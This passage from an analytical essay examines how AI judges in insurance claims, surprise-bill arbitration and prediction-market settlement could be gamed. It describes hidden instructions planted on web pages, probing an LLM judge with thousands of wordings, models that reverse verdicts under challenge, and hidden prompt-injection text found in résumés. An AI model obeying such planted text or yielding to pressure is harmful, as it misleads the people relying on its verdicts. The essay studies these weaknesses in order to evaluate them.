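Most of Cigna's savings may come from doctors who don't contest the cuts. Trilliant suggests that one billing level is worth about $10–40. PHTI reports an estimate that each submission for prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment, costs a provider $20–30. If contesting a downcoded visit costs about as much, a doctor who successfully disputes a $20 cut still loses money. Instead of disputing claims one by one, a doctor with at least five downcoded claims can ask for an exemption, which Cigna grants if at least 80% of the cuts in a reviewed sample were wrong. This helps accurate coders, but it also exempts a doctor who overbills on one in five of those claims, at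 least until Cigna's next check.

It is unclear how widely Cigna has applied the policy. Cantrell reports a pause in California. AASM's *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy*, an undated notice from a sleep medicine association, describes a general pause effective 1 October. But Dai and colleagues wrote in December that the reductions had begun, and DecisionHealth's *E/M* (2026), a trade newsletter, reported in February that the policy had taken effect.

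Other insurers have also reduced payments, and several have paused or withdrawn their policies after complaints. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. PHTI warns that across-the-board cuts may do the most harm to small, rural and independent providers, who are less likely to have AI tools and so less likely to have received the extra revenue that the cuts are meant to recover.

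### Appeals written by AI

Prior authorization resembles the arguments an LLM judge reads more closely than billing does. The provider has to explain in words why the patient needs the treatment. AI tools can draft that explanation, and the insurer may use AI to sort and evaluate it. Participants in the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software sends messages back and forth. Each round costs the provider $20–30 and the insurer an estimated $40–50, so cheaper letters don't necessarily make the process cheaper.

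The same tools write appeals, and a patient can ask an ordinary chatbot to do it, which could help a lot of people. PHTI reports that only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage are appealed. At the program's 82% success rate for appeals, 1,000 denials produce 120 appeals and about 98 reversals. If chatbots raised the number of appeals to 300 and the success rate fell to 60% because some of the new cases were weaker, there would be 180 reversals, and many of the additional patients would be getting treatment they should have had in the first place.

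But some of those reversals might be undeserved. If the insurer used a model to decide appeals, and that model reversed itself as readily as GPT-4o did when researchers challenged its verdicts, a fluent letter could win without adding any facts. The PHTI participants worried that AI-written justifications might raise approval rates and spending, but a higher approval rate wouldn't show whether the letters contained better information or were just more persuasive.

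Some insurers are trying to avoid the exchange of letters by deciding during the visit. In one of PHTI's examples, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, and the software replies that it could approve 12 immediately and lists what it would need to approve more. Cleveland Clinic and Optum reported that a pilot for drug prescriptions cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. These are their own figures, but they suggest that many disputes are about paperwork. Instant answers also make it much easier to search for an exploit.

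### Surprise bills and human arbitrators

Human arbitrators decide one large class of American billing disputes, which makes it a useful comparison with AI adjudication. A patient may go to a hospital in their insurer's network and get a bill from an anaesthetist outside it. The No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, protects the patient from such a bill and lets the provider and insurer take their disagreement to arbitration.

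The method is final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator has to pick one of the two, as Jones Day's *New Rule Amends No Surprises Act Dispute Process* (2026) explains. In theory this keeps both sides reasonable, because an extreme offer is likely to lose. That restraint weakens if one side wins most of the time, since that side can ask for more with less risk of losing.

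Both sides pay an administrative fee to the government, and the loser pays the arbitrator. *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, from CHIR, a health policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that the administrative fee fell from $115 to $15 for disputes filed after 3 June 2026. The ERISA Industry Committee (ERIC, 2026), which lobbies for large employers, puts the arbitrator's fee at $425 to $1,150.

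Suppose the provider asks for $1,000, the insurer offers $300, and the arbitrator charges $600. If providers win 85% of the time, the extra $700 is worth $595 on average. The provider pays the arbitrator only when it loses, which costs $90 on average, and pays the $15 fee either way. Each dispute brings in about $490 on average, before staff costs. With these fees and odds, filing is profitable when the two offers are more than about $124 apart, compared with about $241 at the old fee of $115. The fee cut therefore makes many smaller disputes worth filing, especially for a company that files so many that each one takes little staff time.

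According to ERIC, regulators expected about 17,000 No Surprises Act disputes a year, but parties filed more than 4.5 million from mid-2022 through 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* reports 532,548 payment decisions in the last quarter of 2025. In 87% of them, the payment exceeded the qualifying payment amount, a benchmark based on what the insurer pays providers in its network.

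Georgetown CHIR estimates that the process cost more than $22.4 billion over four years. The emergency physicians' association, ACEP, replies in *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026) that the analysis uses a benchmark that a federal appeals court has found unlawful and overlooks insurers' role in increasing the number of disputes. If the benchmark is too low, a fair award would also exceed it, so the 87% figure doesn't show that arbitrators award too much.

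### The lawsuits against HaloMD

HaloMD, a company that handles disputes for doctors and clinics, is the largest filer. It initiated 19% of all disputes in each of the last two quarters of 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare. Anthem Blue Cross, a California insurer owned by Elevance Health, alleged that HaloMD and its clients had brought at least 1,500 disputes against it between January 2024 and August 2025 and that nearly half were ineligible, TechTarget reports. In a similar case in Georgia, Elevance alleged that HaloMD and two medical groups had filed thousands of ineligible disputes to overwhelm the arbitrators. Elevance said some of these disputes were about bills that had already been through arbitration or services the patient's plan didn't cover.

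HaloMD argues that insurers sue to intimidate providers into accepting low payments. Its chief external affairs officer, Patrick Velliky, also says the No Surprises Act is lowering spending on out-of-network care, although Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Why HaloMD became a target* that research suggests the opposite.

Courts in California, Texas and Georgia dismissed the insurers' cases in 2026. The California judge ruled on 9 April that the Act limits court review of arbitration results, and that Anthem would have to take its complaints about the system to Congress. The Georgia judge held that ruling on the insurer's claims would mean second-guessing arbitrators who had already found the disputes eligible, Healthcare Dive reports. HaloMD's president overstated the Georgia ruling, which was about the court's power to hear the case, by saying it rejected the idea that providers' success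 "must mean the system is broken". Neither the California nor the Georgia decision established whether HaloMD had knowingly filed ineligible disputes. The insurers have appealed both decisions, to the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, according to Georgetown's litigation tracker (*Anthem Blue Cross Life and Health Insurance Company et al. v. HaloMD* and *Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia Inc. v. HaloMD LLC*).

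The limits on court review can hurt providers too. The O'Neill Institute's *California Court Issues First Decision in Insurer Lawsuits* notes that federal appeals courts have largely refused to let providers sue insurers to enforce awards.

Insurers challenged 42% of disputes as ineligible in the second half of 2025, but they have a reason to challenge freely, and some of those disputes may have been eligible. HFMA lists some common faults, such as filing again over similar services during a 90-day waiting period, or using the federal system when state law applies. A filer could make either mistake honestly, but with a fee of $15 per dispute it has little reason to be careful. In the example above, an ineligible dispute that got past the arbitrator would be worth about $505 before the administrative fee. If each rejected dispute cost the filer only that fee, it would break even with 3% of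 its ineligible disputes getting through, compared with 23% at the old fee. This calculation leaves out staff time and any legal risk.

The rule that cut the fee is also meant to keep ineligible disputes out of the federal process. CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026), released on 28 May by the agency that runs Medicare, requires insurers to state whether a bill falls under that process and arbitrators to decide eligibility within five business days of their final selection. It also lets filers combine up to 50 items in one dispute and creates a registry of insurers. The lower fee applied within days of publication, but the eligibility deadline was delayed until the government's computer system was ready. The government did not announce a central platform for managing disputes until November, according to Vaidya's *Feds unveil portal to track No Surprises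 disputes* (2026).

HaloMD doesn't seem to have found a special way of persuading arbitrators. Georgetown CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* reports that it won 87% and 82% of its disputes in the first two quarters of 2025, when providers as a whole won 88%. Unless its cases were weaker than other providers', its advantage came from filing so many disputes. Heavy filing and a high win rate before an AI adjudicator therefore wouldn't prove that a party had found a quirk in the model, since the same pattern has appeared with human arbitrators.

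Replacing the arbitrators with a single AI model would give high-volume filers such as HaloMD a new opportunity to test which wording wins more often. HaloMD brings more than 100,000 disputes a quarter, over 30 times the roughly 3,200 decisions it would need to detect a five-percentage-point effect of wording on its win rate before one judge.

### Photographs of damage

Home and motor insurers often ask customers for photographs of the damage and may use software to estimate the repair cost. Image generators have made it easy to produce a picture of a dent that doesn't exist, and language models can write a matching repair invoice. The main sources of figures on such fraud are insurers and companies that sell detection software, and both benefit from high numbers. An insurer that starts scanning every photograph will also find more fakes, even if customers send no more than before.

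A fake photograph deceives the model without exploiting a quirk in it. If the picture is good enough, it would also fool an experienced human assessor, and the model's estimate may be accurate for the damage shown. A model would have a quirk if it priced a real dent higher because the driver had photographed it in the rain. A better model would correct that error but might still accept the fake, which the insurer can catch only by looking beyond the picture, for example by inspecting the car.

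False evidence can also exploit a weakness in the AI judge, since a forged picture that wouldn't fool a person may still get past the model. Insurers that pay small claims without human review are the most exposed to this.

### How much of this exploits a model

The anaemia codes resemble the fake dent more than the dent in the rain. If the patient didn't have the condition, the claim was false, and even a perfect judge who saw only the claim would have paid it. The same is true of an ineligible dispute that lists the wrong plan details. Neither depends on how a model reasons, though both can be fraud if the sender knows the truth.

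None of these studies or lawsuits documents a provider getting a better decision from an insurer's model by changing the wording without changing the facts. The closest is the concern at PHTI's workshop that AI-written justifications might raise approval rates. Nearly everything on record is the ordinary pursuit of revenue with better tools, including fuller notes, higher codes, automatic cuts and mass filing, along with some billing at the audited hospital system that the records didn't support.

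Exploits of insurers' models may still exist. An insurer could look for them by comparing its model's approvals with those of reviewers who see the same facts in neutral wording. Insurers readily publish evidence that hospitals overbill, but they have less reason to publish a test showing that their own software is easy to sway.

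## Whether prediction markets expose a judge's weaknesses

A betting market might expose a flaw in an AI judge even if its operator would rather not disclose it, because anyone who can predict the judge's rulings can profit by trading, and those trades move a public price.

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts on uncertain events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two leading markets, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

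Resolution is the decision that settles a contract and determines who receives the money. At Kalshi, employees check the sources named in the contract. Polymarket relies on UMA, a system that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single party can secretly change). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how UMA works. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up money as a bond. The proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days, which happens about 98.5% of the time. A disputed outcome can go to a vote among the owners of UMA's digital tokens, whose votes count in proportion to the tokens they commit. Voters on the losing side forfeit some tokens. This penalty should encourage honest votes, but it also gives voters a reason to side with whichever outcome they expect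 the majority to choose.

Votes are becoming more common. In April 2026, 230 Polymarket contracts went to a vote, up from 79 six months earlier, Market Briefs reports.

### Hall's case for a fixed AI judge

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposed letting an LLM judge settle contracts. Whoever creates a contract would choose the exact model version, the prompt and the information sources before trading starts, and record them on the blockchain. Traders could inspect these choices and stay away if they disliked them. When the contract ends, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who wins.

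Such a judge owns no tokens, places no bets and can't take a bribe, and nobody can change the rules after people have bet. Hall admits that a model may misread an article or invent a fact, but argues that traders who know which model they face "can price in its foibles", so the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." He also expects some attempts to plant false stories, and recommends starting with low-stakes contracts.

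The publisher, a16z, is a venture capital firm that invests in the field. Hall works with its research lab and advises blockchain projects.

The openness that lets traders price in a flaw also makes flaws cheaper to find. Kota reports that UMA's own experimental AI resolves a question for about half a cent. At that price, the roughly 3,200 decisions needed to detect a five-point effect of wording would cost $16, and a trader could run them privately. A platform that commits to a model in advance also can't replace it without breaking its promise to traders, even if it discovers a flaw on the second day of trading. Even if the platform keeps the same model, the web pages it reads still change.

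### A price of 45 cents

Suppose a contract asks whether a minister will resign by June, and the true chance is 30%. The AI judge recognises every real resignation, but in another 15 out of 100 cases it mistakes a rumour for one. It therefore answers "yes" 45% of the time.

Traders who know this will buy at any price below 45 cents, so the price rises to about 45. Hall is right that the price then reflects the flaw, and anyone who buys at 45 cents gets a fair bet. But people who understood the minister and not the model sold earlier for too little, and those who sold at 30 cents lose an average of 15 cents per contract.

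Someone who reads the price in a newspaper can't tell how much of it reflects the chance of resignation and how much reflects the judge's errors. A price of 45 cents fits a 45% chance of resignation and a sound judge. It also fits a 30% chance and this faulty judge, or a 40% chance and a judge that is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. Past results may not help either. If 1,000 similar contracts trade at 45 cents, about 450 will pay out, so the prices will look accurate to anyone who counts payouts instead of resignations.

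A second contract on the same event with a different judge would reveal more. If it traded at 30 cents, outsiders would learn that traders expect the two judges to disagree, though not which one is wrong. Hall warns that contract creators might choose different models, which would divide trading among them, but the variety would also make flaws easier to see. Gensyn, which is developing its own AI judge, suggests in *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* that extra markets on the judge's decisions could be one way to audit it.

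Traders already take the habits of human voters into account. In *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds*, a trader known as RememberAmalek admits to betting on how UMA will rule instead of on the event. Barron's (2026) found that the price of a contract about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord. But the announcement was public, so anyone could act on it.

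A trader who can use an exploit at will has a strong incentive to keep it private. Suppose she can make the model answer "yes" whatever the minister does. If she can buy 100,000 contracts at 30 cents each, she pays $30,000 and collects $100,000. If she reveals the exploit first, other people will buy too, or the platform will cancel the contract, and she will lose most of her profit. So she stays quiet at least until she has bought her contracts, and she buys slowly to avoid moving the price. To other traders, it looks as if someone has inside information about the minister. A reward for reporting the flaw would have to compete with her $70,000 profit.

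Once a trader with an exploit holds "yes" contracts, she might benefit from publicity, because a rumour that the judge will say "yes" would let her sell at a higher price without using the exploit.

The value of the verdict in the formula for the gain per use is normally fixed. A patient can't make a $2,000 claim worth more by finding a better exploit. In a prediction market, however, anyone can buy a stake in the verdict, and the size of that stake depends only on how many contracts other people will sell cheaply. Searching for an exploit can therefore be profitable for someone who would otherwise have no interest in the case.

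### What bettors have done to win

So far, the well-documented cases involve human judges or simple data feeds. Some people tampered with the source a judge relied on, and others influenced the judge. An AI judge would help in some of the cases where people influenced the judge, but in few of those where they tampered with the source.

On 15 November 2025, someone edited the online map of the war in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad just before a Polymarket contract on the town's capture settled. The winners were paid, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. According to Responsible Statecraft, a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit. Kyiv Post's *A War Turned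 Into a Global Casino* reports that the institute confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", but this doesn't establish that whoever made it had placed a bet. Under the institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, the map now carries a notice while staff are changing it.

An honest and competent judge who had only that map would have made the same mistake. The same applies to a judge who had only the readings from a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, which recorded two sudden spikes in April 2026. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause and that the French weather service filed a complaint about possible tampering. Internet users suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

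Polymarket's prices did not reveal that the temperature sensor used to settle bets was exposed to tampering. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the sensor stood on a public road, that the price implied a less than 1% chance of the temperature passing the level in question, and that an unknown user made around $34,000. If many traders had recognised how exposed the sensor was, bets on the unlikely temperatures should have cost more. Either nobody else had thought of tampering with it, or those who had were keeping quiet.

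News reports can be a source too. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a *Times of Israel* reporter, wrote a short post saying that an Iranian missile had landed in an open area and hurt nobody. The post mattered to a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Strangers then threatened his life and his family. One message, which The Washington Post (2026) reviewed, gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian published the threats in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026). Reporters would be just as exposed to such threats if an LLM judge relied on news reports.

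A source can also fail without manipulation. One contract depended on when the website of a US government agency showed that the 2025 shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until a day later, so traders who had correctly picked 12 November lost.

In other disputes, people could see the facts but disagreed about the verdict. One contract, with over $200 million in trading, depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. UMA's voters resolved the contract as "No". Traders complained that a few large holders had decided the result, and UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. The dispute proves little about corruption, since people could honestly disagree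 about whether the outfit was a suit.

The resolution of a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States is harder to defend. According to Gensyn, a single holder with more than 25% of the voting tokens forced a "Yes" without any evidence that the two countries had signed, and about $7 million in bets settled on that result.

Many voters have bets on the contracts they judge. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reports that at least one voter had a stake in the result in roughly one dispute in five, and that the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes. Barron's found a higher rate of voters with stakes.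 Some voters had live bets in 36 of 50 randomly sampled contracts that went to a vote over four months, and they always voted for the side they had bet on.

An honest voter who believes the answer is "No" would also bet on "No", so the perfect match between bets and votes doesn't show how many votes the money changed. A judge with no bets would remove that doubt, which is the strongest argument for Hall's proposal.

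Fixing the rules before betting starts would also prevent complaints about instructions added later. In June 2026, traders disputed a Polymarket contract on a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy. Polymarket had added a note on 1 June that confirmation after the contract's time frame didn't count, and the vote upheld "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. One trader argued that the voters had no choice because they had to follow the platform's rules. Reticulating's *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* makes a similar point about a different contract, where voters received instructions that the original bettors had never seen.

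An AI judge wouldn't settle what an ambiguous contract ought to mean. A $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", as Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. If the judge had been a fixed AI model, traders could have asked it beforehand whether an interim agreement would count. That would have made the verdict more predictable but not necessarily more reasonable. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

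The same web page can carry two kinds of attack on an LLM judge: a false report of a resignation, which could deceive a careful person as well as the model, and a hidden instruction to answer "yes", which works only on the model.

### How often AI judges reach the settled answer

Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, tested a system built on GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. They work on Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains and hopes to offer AI judges. The system searched the web, collected the full text of the pages it found and chose an answer. It was right on 89.3% of all outcomes, including 99.7% of those in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics.

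A finished football game has an official score, but political contracts more often depend on what counts as an agreement or when something took effect. The system struggled with dates and with counting events over a period. These difficult contracts, like borderline insurance claims, also offer the best opportunities for an exploit.

Contracts that people had already disputed are a harder test. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (April 2026), Wen, Zhou and Huang tested five models on 259 of these contracts. They asked each model about each contract three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 232 cases, or 89.58%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed in 88%, GPT-4o in 78% and a version of GPT-4o built for web search in 71%.

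The results are encouraging, but although the researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, a web search could still have turned up later reports of the outcome. The researchers also compared the models with chance and not with a judge that always answers "no", which could do well if most of these contracts settled as "no".

The models were much worse at predicting which contracts people would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A platform therefore can't rely on a model to pick out the risky contracts from their wording and send only those to people.

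Using several models instead of one improved accuracy only slightly in a test Kota ran in May 2026. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. DeepSeek alone scored 82.42%, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence scored 83.43%. If three judges were each right 82% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. These models tended to fail on the same questions, so a trader who finds a question that fools one has a good chance of fooling the others.

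Letting the models debate lowered their accuracy to about 76%, worse than any of them achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. That explanation fits the earlier experiments, where judges gave up correct verdicts under pressure.

When all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.87% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, which implies that the vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. Kota suggests sending those to people. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better, especially on questions that mainly require careful reading.

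### Agreement with past votes is not resistance

These tests measure how often a model reaches the settled answer when nobody is trying to fool it. People wrote most past web pages for human readers. Suppose a certain kind of planted page reverses a model's answer every time. If none of the 259 disputes involved such a page, the model's score of 89.58% would be the same without the flaw.

A high average also gives little protection when an attacker can choose the contract, because she needs only one wrong verdict, on the question she has bet on. A judge that answers consistently may still change its verdict under pressure. Wen and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all three times on 96% of contracts, but the newer Claude 4.6 Opus also looked consistent in the *Jagged Judges* experiment until researchers repeatedly challenged its answers.

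UMA's past votes aren't always right, either. On a contract like the minerals deal, a model would lose a point for correctly reporting that nobody had signed, because the voters decided otherwise. If it learned to copy the voters perfectly, it would copy their mistakes too.

Gensyn uses a model's error rate to set the voting threshold in a design where the model answers first and token holders can overturn its answer only by a large majority. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 95%. An attacker then needs 95% of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only a little over 5% to block the correction of a wrong one. Gensyn measures the overall risk by weighting how easy each attack is by how often the opportunity arises, and gets 4.75%, compared with 50% when bettors can influence the first answer.

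The calculation assumes that an attacker can't change the 5% error rate. With an exploit that works at will, she can make the model wrong whenever she wants, and the high threshold then makes the false verdict hard to overturn. Gensyn says that nine wallets control nearly half of UMA's voting power, or around 5% each on average, so a typical one could come close to blocking a correction by itself. Gensyn acknowledges that LLMs' predictable kinds of mistakes make a judge cheap to attack. It recommends auditing a model on settled questions before use, but an audit of ordinary past questions, like the accuracy tests, would miss mistakes that appear only under attack.

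### Bets on the price of bitcoin

The clearest measurement of manipulation comes from contracts that need no judgement. In a paper first posted in June 2026, Dai, Jia and Yu studied a Polymarket contract that pays if bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A data feed settles it by arithmetic. Someone who holds the contract can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above its starting level.

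In the model, bitcoin dealers can't tell whether a late buyer has real news or just a bet to protect, so they raise the price less in response to any late purchase. This makes buying bitcoin late cheaper, but it also makes the price less informative. It restrains the manipulator too, because if she pushed the price up every time, dealers would discount late orders so heavily that her purchases would stop working.

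Manipulation costs ordinary bettors money. When someone buys the contract, dealers become more suspicious of late bitcoin purchases, so the closing price tends to be slightly lower, which hurts everyone who bet on a rise. The manipulator can offset this by pushing the price up herself, but an ordinary buyer can't and so collects less on average for the same price.

After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, a large bitcoin exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement. A side that traders gave a 90–100% chance of winning just before the end lost 1% of the time in most windows, but 34% of the time in windows with an unusually large late push against it. Late news could also cause upsets, but part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, and the matching increase for the fifteen-minute contract was only about 7%.

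Dai, Jia and Yu identified 821 likely manipulators among some 243,000 traders. Over two months, these 821 traders made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the other windows, while small traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers picked the 821 because they had profited, so their high profits aren't independent proof of manipulation.

The best evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket changed the rule and soon began settling on the average price over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push could then move the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late pushes largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer won more often than usual. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Past winners would probably have done worse anyway, but a drop that large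 suggests the old rule had been their main source of profit.

This was tampering with a source, and it shows how profitable a known weakness can be even when the judge makes no calculation errors. Traders kept pricing some outcomes as nearly certain even though a last-second push could overturn them. Researchers found the pattern in the public record of trades. Bloomberg reported their findings on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the new rule on 30 July. The researchers depended on public records, and most insurers, schools and arbitration bodies keep their equivalent records private.

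### Markets that pay for evidence

A price shows what traders expect but not why. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes paying traders for their reasons too. Some of these researchers work at Gensyn.

Traders take turns stating the probability of an event, and each earns or loses money depending on whether they improved on the previous estimate. If the event happens, the payment is a constant, β, times the difference between the logarithms of the new and old probabilities. With β at $100, someone who raises the estimate from 30% to 60% wins about $69 if the event happens and loses about $56 if it doesn't. On average, traders do best by stating what they believe.

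In an evidence market, good evidence lowers β for everyone who comes later and earns its contributor a payment. For a given reduction in β, the payment is largest when the market is most uncertain. If a trader leaves the estimate at 50% but submits evidence that reduces β from $100 to $90, she earns about $7 whatever happens. At an estimate of 95%, the same reduction would earn her about $2 on average.

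In the example of the minister, a reader could look up why the price was 45 cents. If the evidence consisted of rumours, the reader might suspect the judge. But someone with a secret exploit would still earn more by trading on it than by submitting an explanation of it.

The design also needs a way to decide which evidence is good, and Hossain and colleagues use an LLM judge for this. For events with an outside result, they measure the value of evidence by how much it changes the judge's own estimate. They argue that a competent judge won't respond to irrelevant or false material. But if the judge has a quirk, the market pays people for text that triggers it.

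The proposal is riskier for questions without an outside result, such as which of two models is better at a task. For these questions, the accumulated evidence determines the winner, so the judge directly affects the bets when it accepts or rejects evidence. A trader can challenge a decision by putting up money and writing a counterargument, and loses the money if the judge doesn't reverse the decision. This should discourage hopeless challenges, but it won't discourage a trader who has learned that the judge gives way when challenged, as GPT-4o often did in Dutta and Moharir's experiment.

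Hossain and colleagues prove that traders gain almost nothing by withholding evidence, but they assume that nobody fabricates evidence. They accept that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure" and that a real-money version would need much more work.

### Where nobody trades on verdicts

Gensyn expects the same pressures to affect LLM judges that screen résumés or rule on moderation appeals. Those systems have no public market price that could indicate a weakness, even ambiguously.

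In arbitration, settlement offers are the closest equivalent to prediction market prices. If both sides of a $100,000 dispute expect an even chance of winning, they might settle for about $50,000, ignoring costs. A contractor who knows an exploit in the AI arbitrator that raises her chance to 60% would refuse anything under $60,000. The owner can't tell whether she refused because of an exploit or because she has a strong document he hasn't read yet. Settlement offers are usually private, so other owners learn nothing from her refusal.

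How often owners and contractors decline the AI Arbitrator could be a rough signal, but each side has other reasons to decline, such as wanting to question witnesses.

In insurance, the fees that consultants charge might be evidence of a flaw in the model. If many clinics pay $40 a claim for help with wording, they presumably expect it to earn them more than $40. But like the 45-cent contract, the fee has two possible explanations, because the consultant may be exploiting the model or simply finding missing records. In grading, the price of coaching is even weaker evidence, since students also pay tutors to teach them the subject.

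An operator could create the missing price by letting people bet on whether an independent expert would uphold a verdict. Traders would then have a reason to look for mistakes, and the operator could send cases with low prices for review. For grades and medical claims, traders would need access to private files. The bets would also give strangers a financial reason to pressure the expert, as bettors pressured Fabian over a missile that had landed in an open field.

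## How quickly exploits spread

Job applicants and researchers have used TikTok, Reddit and X to share tricks for fooling AI screeners, whereas a trader with an exploit has good reason to keep it secret. How far an exploit spreads depends mainly on how easy it is to copy, whether the people using it can see that it worked, how many institutions it works on, and how soon somebody fixes the flaw.

The easiest exploit to copy is a fixed piece of text. An exploit that depends on knowing which claims are borderline is harder to copy, because that takes experience that a billing company can't put in a post. How quickly a flaw is repaired matters a great deal because the number of people exploiting it can compound. If ten people use a trick and the number doubles every month, 640 people will be using it after six months and about 41,000 after a year.

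An exploit also tends to be fixed sooner when it spreads. The exploit in the clinic example lasts about 100 uses on average if the insurer repairs the model as soon as it notices. If the clinic tells 19 others, each of the 20 gets about five uses. People with a valuable exploit and many cases therefore tend to keep quiet, and the tricks in public posts are probably the ones that were easy to find, so little can be inferred about private tricks from counts of known ones.

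Such counts also measure attempts, not successes. Counting successes requires comparing the verdicts with the correct ones, which hardly anyone has done for a working AI adjudicator. The best measurement comes from a scoring system that didn't use AI.

### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education, income and composition. In urban areas, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials got hold of the formula, far more families began to score at or just below the cutoff than just above it.

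According to the working paper, Camacho and Conover (2010), the officials received the formula sometime after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. The drop appeared in 1998 and grew until 2003. Manipulation therefore showed up about four years after the first interviews, but at most a year and a half after the officials received the formula. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no such drop.

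Politicians had gamed the system differently before 1998. Many voters thought an interview was enough to qualify, so some mayors arranged a lot of interviews just before elections.

Some of the later cheating was plain copying. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

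Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of around 40 million, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed the help anyway, so the money wasn't all wasted. The government introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, about five years after the manipulation appeared. According to research the paper cites, individuals manipulated the new questionnaire too.

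Conditions were close to ideal for the exploit to spread quickly. An official with the formula could work out a family's score in advance and know what would succeed. The same formula applied in every town, and fixing it took years. The officials also had a motive, and the drop at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer.

However, they seem to have falsified answers rather than exploited a quirk, and unlike applicants or claimants, they controlled the data entry. Outsiders facing an AI adjudicator would probably be slower unless they could test a submission beforehand, as the Resolution Simulator allows.

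### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

The largest count of attempts against AI screeners comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for deliberately hidden text.

Their software first looked for text that a computer could extract but a person could hardly see, and found some in about 2% of résumés. GPT-5 then read the suspicious passages and judged whether somebody had hidden them to influence the screening or they were harmless leftovers from a template or file conversion. The researchers also ran a second method, in which a model compared pictures of the pages with the extracted text, and they checked samples from both methods by hand. They estimate that 86% of the résumés flagged by the first method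 contained deliberately hidden text.

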